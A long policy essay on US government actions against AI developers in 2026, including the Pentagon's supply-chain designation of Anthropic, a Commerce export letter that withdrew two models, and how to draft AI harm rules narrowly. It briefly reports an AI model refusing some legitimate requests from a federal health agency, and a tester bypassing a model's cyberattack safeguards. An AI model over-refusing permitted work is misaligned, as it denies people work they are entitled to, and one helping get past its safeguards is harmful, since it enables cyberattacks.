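The problem is who decides what counts as ideology. Trump's definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both and disagree about them, so truthful answers to many questions would have to discuss them. By Kagan's test, a rule against dogmas "such as DEI" is as viewpoint-based as a rule against dogmas such as colour-blindness would be. Omitting DEI from the instructions helps, but the order still names it, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser,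 has said the order is mainly aimed at DEI.

EFF (2026) raised a more basic problem when it and allied groups wrote to a federal agency about a related proposal. A developer can't finish training a useful model without choosing which answers are better, so there is no purely factual version for the government to buy. An official who enforces neutrality is therefore partly enforcing their own idea of it. Models can still differ in how slanted they are, and it is reasonable to want one that reports evidence fairly.

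The Supreme Court has generally let the government decide what its money pays for. But in 2013 it struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was funding. Whether the "woke AI" order has the same defect may depend on how companies respond. If they sell agencies a specially configured version, the condition affects only what the government buys. If they retrain the one model that everybody uses, for fear of losing federal business, the government's preference will also affect people who have no dealings with it. Banks have often reacted this way to vague signals from regulators.

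The order is better described as combining a real concern about accuracy with an open dislike of one set of ideas. It is not a pretext, because its title names its political target.

### From federal purchases to every chatbot

On 1 July 2026, a year after Trump recommended hesitancy about regulating the private market, his administration's Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on AI. The agency had previously warned payment companies about political discrimination. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies might be breaking the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices if their chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" or if they train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

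The proposal's main target was a Colorado law that requires people who develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) wrote that the law "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' output to suit the state's ideology, and that federal rules would override it where the two conflict. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* argues that such laws push developers towards a government's preferred idea of fairness. xAI sued Colorado on similar grounds.

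Colorado's safety rationale is easier to defend than that criticism suggests. Software that rejects job applicants because of their race does identifiable harm, and a state can forbid it without regulating what a chatbot says about racism. But a cautious developer may decide that the cheapest way to comply is to make its general model blander on every subject involving race. The criticism is strongest on this point, and Colorado's lawmakers could have reduced the risk by limiting the duty to decisions about people and stating that it doesn't cover a model's answers to questions.

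The FTC's proposal has the same problem on a larger scale, because it concerns the answers themselves. The law firm BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one involved a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff, an ordinary false claim about a product. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency names no consumer who was deceived. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

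The FTC has a legitimate role here. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral but secretly trained it to favour one party, customers would have a fair complaint. The agency could pursue it by comparing the company's promise with its conduct, without ruling on which ideas are ideological. BCLP expects companies to manage the risk mostly through disclosures.

R Street's article accepts that many models reflect elite biases but warns conservatives against building "a right-coded censorship machine" to fight a left-coded one. It recommends enforcing existing laws against fraud and defamation instead of supervising in advance what AI systems may say. That approach works for harms that have an identifiable victim and are covered by existing law, but it works less well for help with biological weapons, because prosecution would come after people had died.

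## US security powers used on an AI developer

The "woke AI" order and the FTC's proposal openly concern what chatbots say. National security powers have a different purpose, but an official who can shut down a model has leverage over its developer on any subject. In 2026 the Trump administration used such powers twice against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. In June a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest and most powerful models for all users worldwide. Officials gave a security reason each time, but critics suspected that they were acting on a grudge against the company.

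### A law against saboteurs

The Pentagon can't inspect every part of the computer systems it buys, and a router might contain hidden code that copies military messages to a foreign spy agency. In 2010 Congress therefore let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems as a "supply chain risk". The law, known as section 3252, is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Pentagon instructions from 2012 identified the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's main ruling in Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

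The government normally warns a contractor it wants to bar and gives it a chance to reply. Section 3252 lets the secretary skip those steps. Lin wrote that this is presumably because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no constitutional right to them. The secretary must instead find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The power covers only national security systems. It doesn't let him bar a company from working for other agencies, or stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

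A second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar purpose but broader wording. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under this law. Because the Pentagon relied on both laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

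### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

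The Pentagon had a serious argument. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and officials did not want a supplier to add its own limits in wartime. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Government lawyers also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the federal disease-control agency in 2025, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

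Michael was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

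On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

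The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.

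### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252, and that their stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

Her best evidence was about whether the alleged danger existed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that the company only hands over a finished model, and cannot see, alter or switch off the copy the military runs. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone relies on it. Michael repeated his warning in a court statement on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government's lawyers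 then argued that the real worry was a future version that Anthropic might secretly "poison". They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so their only remaining argument was that they distrusted the company.

Officials also acted in ways that were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Three days before announcing the ban, Hegseth threatened to declare Claude essential. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

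The decision was poorly documented. Michael, the official negotiating the contract, produced the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Lin relied partly on the Supreme Court's census ruling.

The evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech was more direct than usual but also easier to dispute. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic used the negotiations for its "own public relations" and became hostile "through the press". Lin treated these passages as direct evidence that officials were punishing criticism. She also read Trump's complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure, but he went on to accuse the company of trying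 to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", which is about the contract. The dates don't settle whether officials were punishing the criticism or the refusal of the contract term. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public statement and made it conditional on the term, but Amodei then refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement.

The government argued that officials angry about speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin concluded instead that Hegseth wanted a public punishment while Michael privately pursued a deal. Both explanations are possible. The ban on contractors' unrelated business is much harder to defend, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it.

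In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the best short case against the ruling. He accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation may reasonably want to know beforehand that nobody outside the chain of command can object. That would justify choosing another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not by itself justify calling the first one an adversary.

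### The Washington ruling

The appeals court in Washington had already been more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

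On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, the lack of a remote off switch did not remove the risk, because Anthropic trains each version of Claude to behave in certain ways and the military will need new versions. He also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without first examining every contractor's every use of Claude.

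Katsas found that any failure to warn Anthropic had done no harm, because the company answered the Pentagon's evidence afterwards and did not change Hegseth's mind. He agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower. He reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion, while Lin also judged Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The judges do disagree about why officials acted. Katsas treated the refusal to accept the term as the security risk itself, so in his view the stated reason was not a pretext.

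That reading makes the definition very broad. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Most commercial software has terms that forbid some uses. A mapping company that refused to let the Pentagon use its maps for air strikes could arguably be a supply-chain risk too, if officials thought the refusal endangered national security. CCIA, a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's own definitions.

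Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made the same point in dissent. She thought words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the law to deception, so it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Such a threat can work even if nobody carries it out, as it did when a policeman visited Rhode Island's book distributors.

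On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse expects it to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other measures both stand.

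### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

While these cases were in court, Trump set up a process for examining powerful models before release. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, tells the NSA to run a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials were to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which a developer could do three things:

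- ask the government whether its model is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- choose those early partners together with the government.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service analysis for members of Congress, therefore describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. But the disclaimer applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already had the power to license exports.

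At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter ordered it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic can't reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls over access to an AI model.

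### How an "is informed" letter works

Under the Export Administration Regulations, companies need a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. To control something new, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordinarily writes a rule that applies to all exporters, a slow process in which the public may comment. The bureau can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular product now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

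Under a related rule, if an American company gives a foreign engineer in California access to controlled technology, this counts as an export to the engineer's home country. That would explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff.

The government has not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it was probably these regulations. Whether they reach a *hosted* model, one that runs on the company's servers while customers use it over the internet, depends on what counts as the exported item:

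- **The weights.** The regulations most clearly cover these, since a foreign government that obtained them could run the model itself. But Anthropic's weights never leave its servers when a customer in Berlin asks Claude a question. A control on the weights would mainly stop some foreign employees from working on the models, including people who might fix the problem.
- **The answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to use such a tool could therefore be an export. A recipe for soup could not, so a ban on all access needs a further argument, that the model's safeguards can't keep the dangerous answers back.
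- **Access itself.** Officials have not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not go that far.

On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on a related question, foreigners' remote use of advanced American chips and servers. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about renting computing power and doesn't mention access to a model that a company runs for its customers, so it does not obviously settle whether the June letter was lawful.

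The panel that ruled for Daniel Bernstein over his encryption program in 1999 objected to licensing with almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that objection applies here as well. Anthropic received an instruction that took effect the same evening, with no published standard for lifting it.

### Two accounts of the danger

The two sides roughly agree that a tester had found a way past some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, but they disagree about how serious the bypass was.

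David Sacks, who had by then left his job as Trump's AI adviser, defended the government's position, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness and that the result could make a cyberweapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account they reluctantly used the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

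This account is credible for several reasons. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Officials say they made a request before issuing an order. Fable 5 was on general sale, so if the danger was as grave as Sacks described, every day of delay gave attackers another chance. Congress had not given any agency a specific power to stop a dangerous model, so an official who sincerely wanted to stop one would have had to use a power created for another purpose.

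Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about the flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected nobody, because an attacker could switch to another model. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable capabilities. Hegseth publicly welcomed the letter, writing that it showed why the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever".

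Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein described both accounts and called the facts murky. He had filed a brief for Anthropic in the supply-chain case, but considered the letter's legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the March designation.

In June, Amodei disputed the officials' evidence and procedure, but not the principle behind the letter. A few days earlier, he had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

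Anthropic restored both models about two and a half weeks later, on 30 June or 1 July (sources differ). The company and the government settled the terms privately, so outsiders can't tell what ended the dispute. If Anthropic mainly strengthened its safeguards, that would support the government's account, but if officials accepted small changes, the danger may have been modest from the start. Both sides also had reasons to settle quickly regardless of the danger, since Anthropic's customers couldn't use its best products and a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

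### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with limited access at first. The administration had asked for this, according to the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users for models with strong cybersecurity skills, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

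The official's denial and the CNBC account may both be accurate, because a company can follow a request without formally needing approval. GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's flagship three days after the Commerce letter, so OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have thought a staged release was wise. Giving defenders such a model first lets them fix software flaws before attackers can use the model to find them, and both companies had been staging releases voluntarily for that reason.

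In the same week in July, the White House opened the clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for, where government and industry share information about software flaws. The administration finalised its framework for new models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It has not made the text public, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign governments.

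Officials have reportedly exempted American open-weight models from frontier model review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption fits the safety rationale badly, because a company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. There are innocent explanations. Open models may have weaker cyber skills than the best hosted ones, and officials may not want to slow American developers who compete with Chinese open models. Without the text, outsiders cannot check which reason applied.

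Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The best test of that description is what happens to a developer that declines to cooperate, and the only example is disputed. According to Sacks, Anthropic declined a request about a model already on sale and received the letter. No public record shows officials blocking a new release under the framework, and a developer might still be able to refuse to take part without consequences. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that developers of the most capable hosted models have strong reasons to get officials' agreement before release, and that officials can switch a model off within hours.

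China's regulator also keeps its test questions secret, but Chinese officials publish the list of risks that developers must test for. The purpose American officials have published is much narrower and covers only cyberattacks, but they have published none of the detailed conditions.

### The five signs in both cases

| Sign of pretext | Supply-chain designation | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
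| Poor fit with the stated harm | Strong. Officials used a law against sabotage over an open contract dispute, and the bans reached work unrelated to the military | Moderate. The letter covered foreigners only, though Americans can also misuse a model |
| Equal risks left alone | Moderate. The government conceded that other opaque models carried the same technical risk, but other suppliers had not insisted on limits | Unclear. Officials reportedly planned no controls on comparable models, but they did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
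| Another motive stated | Strong. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael's memo complained about the press | Weak. Hegseth gloated, but the letter came from the Commerce Department |
| Earlier dispute | Present, though the government says the dispute was itself the risk | Present, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was months old |
| Withheld evidence | Moderate. Anthropic saw the memo only after suing, and the government then filed everything publicly | Strong. The letter's legal basis, the technical evidence and the settlement all remain private |

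The designation closely resembles the census case. Hegseth announced the result before anyone had written the justification, and the original justification, that Anthropic might switch Claude off in battle, did not hold up when examined. Like the Supreme Court in 2019, Lin had the internal papers and found that the stated reason was a pretext. Her finding is well supported on the sabotage claim but less secure on whether officials were punishing speech, because they also had an obvious reason to be angry about the contract. Lin and Henderson's readings imply that punishing a supplier for refusing a contract term would still be a misuse of a law against saboteurs. Katsas reads the 2018 law as allowing it.

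The evidence of pretext in the Fable case is much weaker. Export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and this one targeted a related harm. An independent party had also reported a real weakness. The old dispute and Hegseth's remark suggest that some officials enjoyed the result, but that would show mixed motives rather than pretext. The withheld evidence is the most important sign, but it could point either way, since officials have a good reason not to publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. That reason doesn't justify withholding the legal basis for the letter or most of the settlement's terms.

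### Where political speech comes in

There is no public evidence that either episode involved censorship of political speech, or that officials demanded changes to what Claude or GPT-5.6 tells users about politics. Fable 5's users lost access to all its answers for a few weeks, whatever the subject or viewpoint.

Lin's finding differs in that it concerns the government punishing a company for the company's own criticism, which can also silence people. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told her that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. But Amodei kept publishing, and Katsas rejected the link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim that officials had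 discriminated against its viewpoint.

The critics' main claim is that if the conditions for releasing a model under the new arrangements are secret, a demand about its content could be hidden among them. An official with 30 days' access to an unreleased model might properly ask the developer to block help with attacks on hospitals. The same official might also mention that the model is rather harsh about deportation raids. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight might change the model in response to both comments. Users would find that the model declined to discuss the raids or discussed them more gently, and would have no way of knowing that an official's remark had led to the change.

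The government could plausibly use the classified test to make secret political demands of a developer. Trump's published order limits the test to cyber capabilities, which leaves less room for such demands than Biden's phrase "harmful or discriminatory outputs" did. But this administration has issued an executive order against certain ideas in AI models, and its attorney general boasted of having an app removed. A demand could be hard to keep secret, since employees leak and developers might complain to the press or sue, as Anthropic did. Outsiders could also ask each new version of a model the same political questions, as the Oversight Board did across ten models. They might notice a sudden change in the answers, but they would still need the government's messages to the developer to know who had asked for it.

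## Defining the harm so that a rule cannot reach political speech

Anthropic won its case against the Pentagon in California and lost in Washington partly because the law at issue there defined a supply-chain risk more broadly. An official who wants to use an AI safety rule against critics would also need wording broad enough to cover them, and whoever drafts the rule decides how broad its wording is.

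### Four ways to word a harm

The state law *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will do so.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to assess and reduce a list of risks. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the list. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is an American bill to protect people under 17 on social media, games and similar services. The KOSA wording in this table comes from the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025).

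| Text | Harm | Minimum severity | Link to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The model must "materially contribute" |
| EU code, on harmful manipulation | "Strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | No number, but the target must be a large population or "high-stakes decision-makers" | The model must enable the distortion |
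| DSA, Article 34 | "Negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security" | None | The effect must stem from the service's design, functioning or use |
| KOSA, Senate version | Seven kinds of harm to minors, including eating disorders, depression and compulsive use | Varies, so depression must have clinically diagnosable symptoms | A "design feature" must be "a contributing factor" |

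SB 53 has the tightest wording but imposes light duties. Developers don't need California's permission to release a model, so the definition hasn't come under the pressure that a licensing rule would create.

### The commissioner and the interview

People who disagree about politics can still agree on whether an accident killed 50 people, but not on what harms civic discourse, a term the DSA doesn't define.

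In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who oversaw the DSA, invoked the clause in a public letter to Elon Musk. Musk was about to interview Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on Musk's platform X. National Review quotes Breton's warning that harmful content around such events might "generate detrimental effects on civic discourse and public security". Free-speech campaigners replied in ARTICLE 19's *Letter to Commissioner Breton* (2024) that spreading newsworthy information "is not, in itself, a systemic risk". TNW (2024) reports that the Commission's president had not approved Breton's letter. Keller, who had defended the DSA as a law about platforms' systems, not speech, wrote that Breton's conduct had "deeply shaken" her faith in that view.

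The letter shows that an official with enforcement powers could read "civic discourse" as covering a candidate's interview. It isn't evidence that the DSA suppressed the interview, which went ahead.

The Commission's record looks better than Breton's letter. Article 34 also lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must assess. According to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, a later EU report warned that removing too much content could damage civic discourse. DW reports that the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor information about advertisements and its refusal to give researchers access. But because the clause supports warnings against both too little and too much moderation, whoever holds the office can choose between them.

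### Capabilities, acts and "design"

A rule against "harmful content" makes someone judge what each answer means, while a rule about a dangerous capability depends on what the model enables people to do, which testers can measure. For example, they could give two groups of people without laboratory training a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and let only one group use the model. If the group with the model does far better, the model is dangerous, and what it writes about immigration doesn't affect that result.

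SB 53 defines the harm by naming specific acts, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers an unsupervised model doing something that would be murder or theft if a human did it. The EU code uses similar wording for weapons and cyberattacks, and includes the risk of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

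The code then puts harmful manipulation on the same list. This category covers distorting the beliefs of large populations "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". A party that sends one leaflet to pensioners and another to students is using persuasion and personalised targeting on a large population. Only the word "distortion" separates this from the listed risk, and losing candidates often think the winner distorted voters' beliefs. The code mentions people who can't detect the influence only as an example, so the influence doesn't have to be hidden. The code doesn't order anyone to block leaflets, but it gives a cautious company a reason to train its model to avoid them.

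KOSA's sponsors chose to regulate design, but their definition of a design feature also covers decisions about speech. It includes anything that will "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". Some of the bill's examples, such as infinite scrolling, push alerts and badges, are easy to change without looking at any posts. But the definition also includes personalised recommendations, which determine which posts users see. A platform that must take reasonable care that its recommendations don't contribute to eating disorders has to decide which posts about food are risky, and it may hide advice written by people who have recovered.

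Keller asked a version of ChatGPT customised for questions about platform regulation which content KOSA would require her to keep from children. It listed nine categories, including violent content, much of which minors have a constitutional right to see. A chatbot is not a legal authority, but Keller thinks people planning their company's compliance could easily reach the same answer. An appeals court provided better evidence when it found that a similar California law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the state".

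In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a version without KOSA's general duty of care, because negotiators had heard concerns that it would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*. The House version requires tools such as controls on who can message a child and a way to opt out of personalised recommendations. Its list of harms covers severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial deception. It leaves out depression and eating disorders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) explains. The bill's Senate sponsors objected, and in August a Senate committee advanced a version that keeps the duty of care. A parent whose child became ill after months of recommended dieting videos would have good reason to side with the senators.

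### The causal link

Almost anything can be "a contributing factor" to a harm, even a bus timetable if rioters came by bus. The word "facilitate" in FOSTA-SESTA caused the same problem for websites, and the problem has now reappeared in bills about chatbots. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in 2026, would make it unlawful to offer chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of speech. John Coleman of FIRE objects in *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (Blaze Media, 2026) that officials would then decide how chatbots may respond.

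SB 53 also requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that the model materially contribute to the deaths or damage. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count unless the model's own contribution was material. A regulator therefore has to explain what the model contributed to the harm.

### Exclusions and additions

SB 53 also excludes information that is already available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another foundation model, the kind of general model it regulates. A developer therefore needn't make its model refuse to discuss the history of nerve gas, which is in any good library. But a model might assemble scattered public facts into a working plan, and the exclusion doesn't cover that plan if nothing substantially similar is available elsewhere.

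Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. That argument would probably fail under SB 53's exclusion because of its condition about other foundation models. Without that condition, every developer could excuse a dangerous ability by pointing to a rival whose model had it too.

KOSA's sponsors added a provision that bars any government body from enforcing the duty of care "based upon the viewpoint of users". This would stop an attorney general from openly pursuing platforms for hosting one side of a debate. But a platform worried about enforcement could still delete that side's posts before any official acted, or delete all posts on the subject.

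An exclusion for political speech protects more speech if it limits the company's duty as well as the official's power. The drafters could state that a model's opinions never put its developer in breach of the rule. A company with that defence has less reason to remove more than the rule requires.

The last drafting choice is who may add a new harm. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so it can't lead to a new category of harm. China's list of risks grows whenever another Chinese rule bans something. The EU code asks companies to look for further risks themselves, and its suggestions include "radicalising, or false content", but also threats to freedom of expression.

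Requiring new legislation doesn't guarantee restraint. Russia's lower house took three days to add unauthorised protest to the country's blocking law. The requirement helps most where legislators can vote against a bill and voters can find out how each legislator voted.

### One rule, drafted twice

Suppose a legislature wants to stop frontier models from helping anyone kill large numbers of people. These two drafts are invented.

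A loose draft of the rule might read, "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent outputs that may contribute to harm to public safety. The agency may identify further harms in guidance."

A tightly drafted rule could read, "A developer shall not release a frontier model that gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or in carrying out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if that help would materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Information that people can find in a similar form without an AI model does not count. No developer breaches this section because of an opinion its model expresses. Only the legislature may add a harm."

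An official wants chatbots to stop writing leaflets for a protest outside an immigration detention centre. The leaflets give a time and a map, and accuse the centre's staff of breaking the law.

Under the loose draft, she writes to the developer that protesters broke a gate at an earlier event and injured two guards. Leaflets brought them there, she argues, so the model's output "may contribute" to harm to public safety, and she asks what the company is doing about it. She doesn't have to mention the opinion in the leaflet, and she may sincerely fear another injury. The company's lawyers find nothing in the rule that excludes leaflets, and leaflets earn the company almost nothing, so it trains the model to decline requests about protests at detention centres. If the company resisted, she could add "civil disorder" to the list of harms in her next guidance.

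Under the tight draft, she has no case, because a leaflet is neither a weapon nor a computer attack. She might then find a leaflet urging readers to overload the centre's visitor-booking website. Overloading the site is arguably a computer attack, but a broken booking page doesn't kill anyone, and reloading a web page takes no special knowledge. The police can still investigate the organisers under ordinary computer crime laws. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would fail the same test, whatever the novice's politics.

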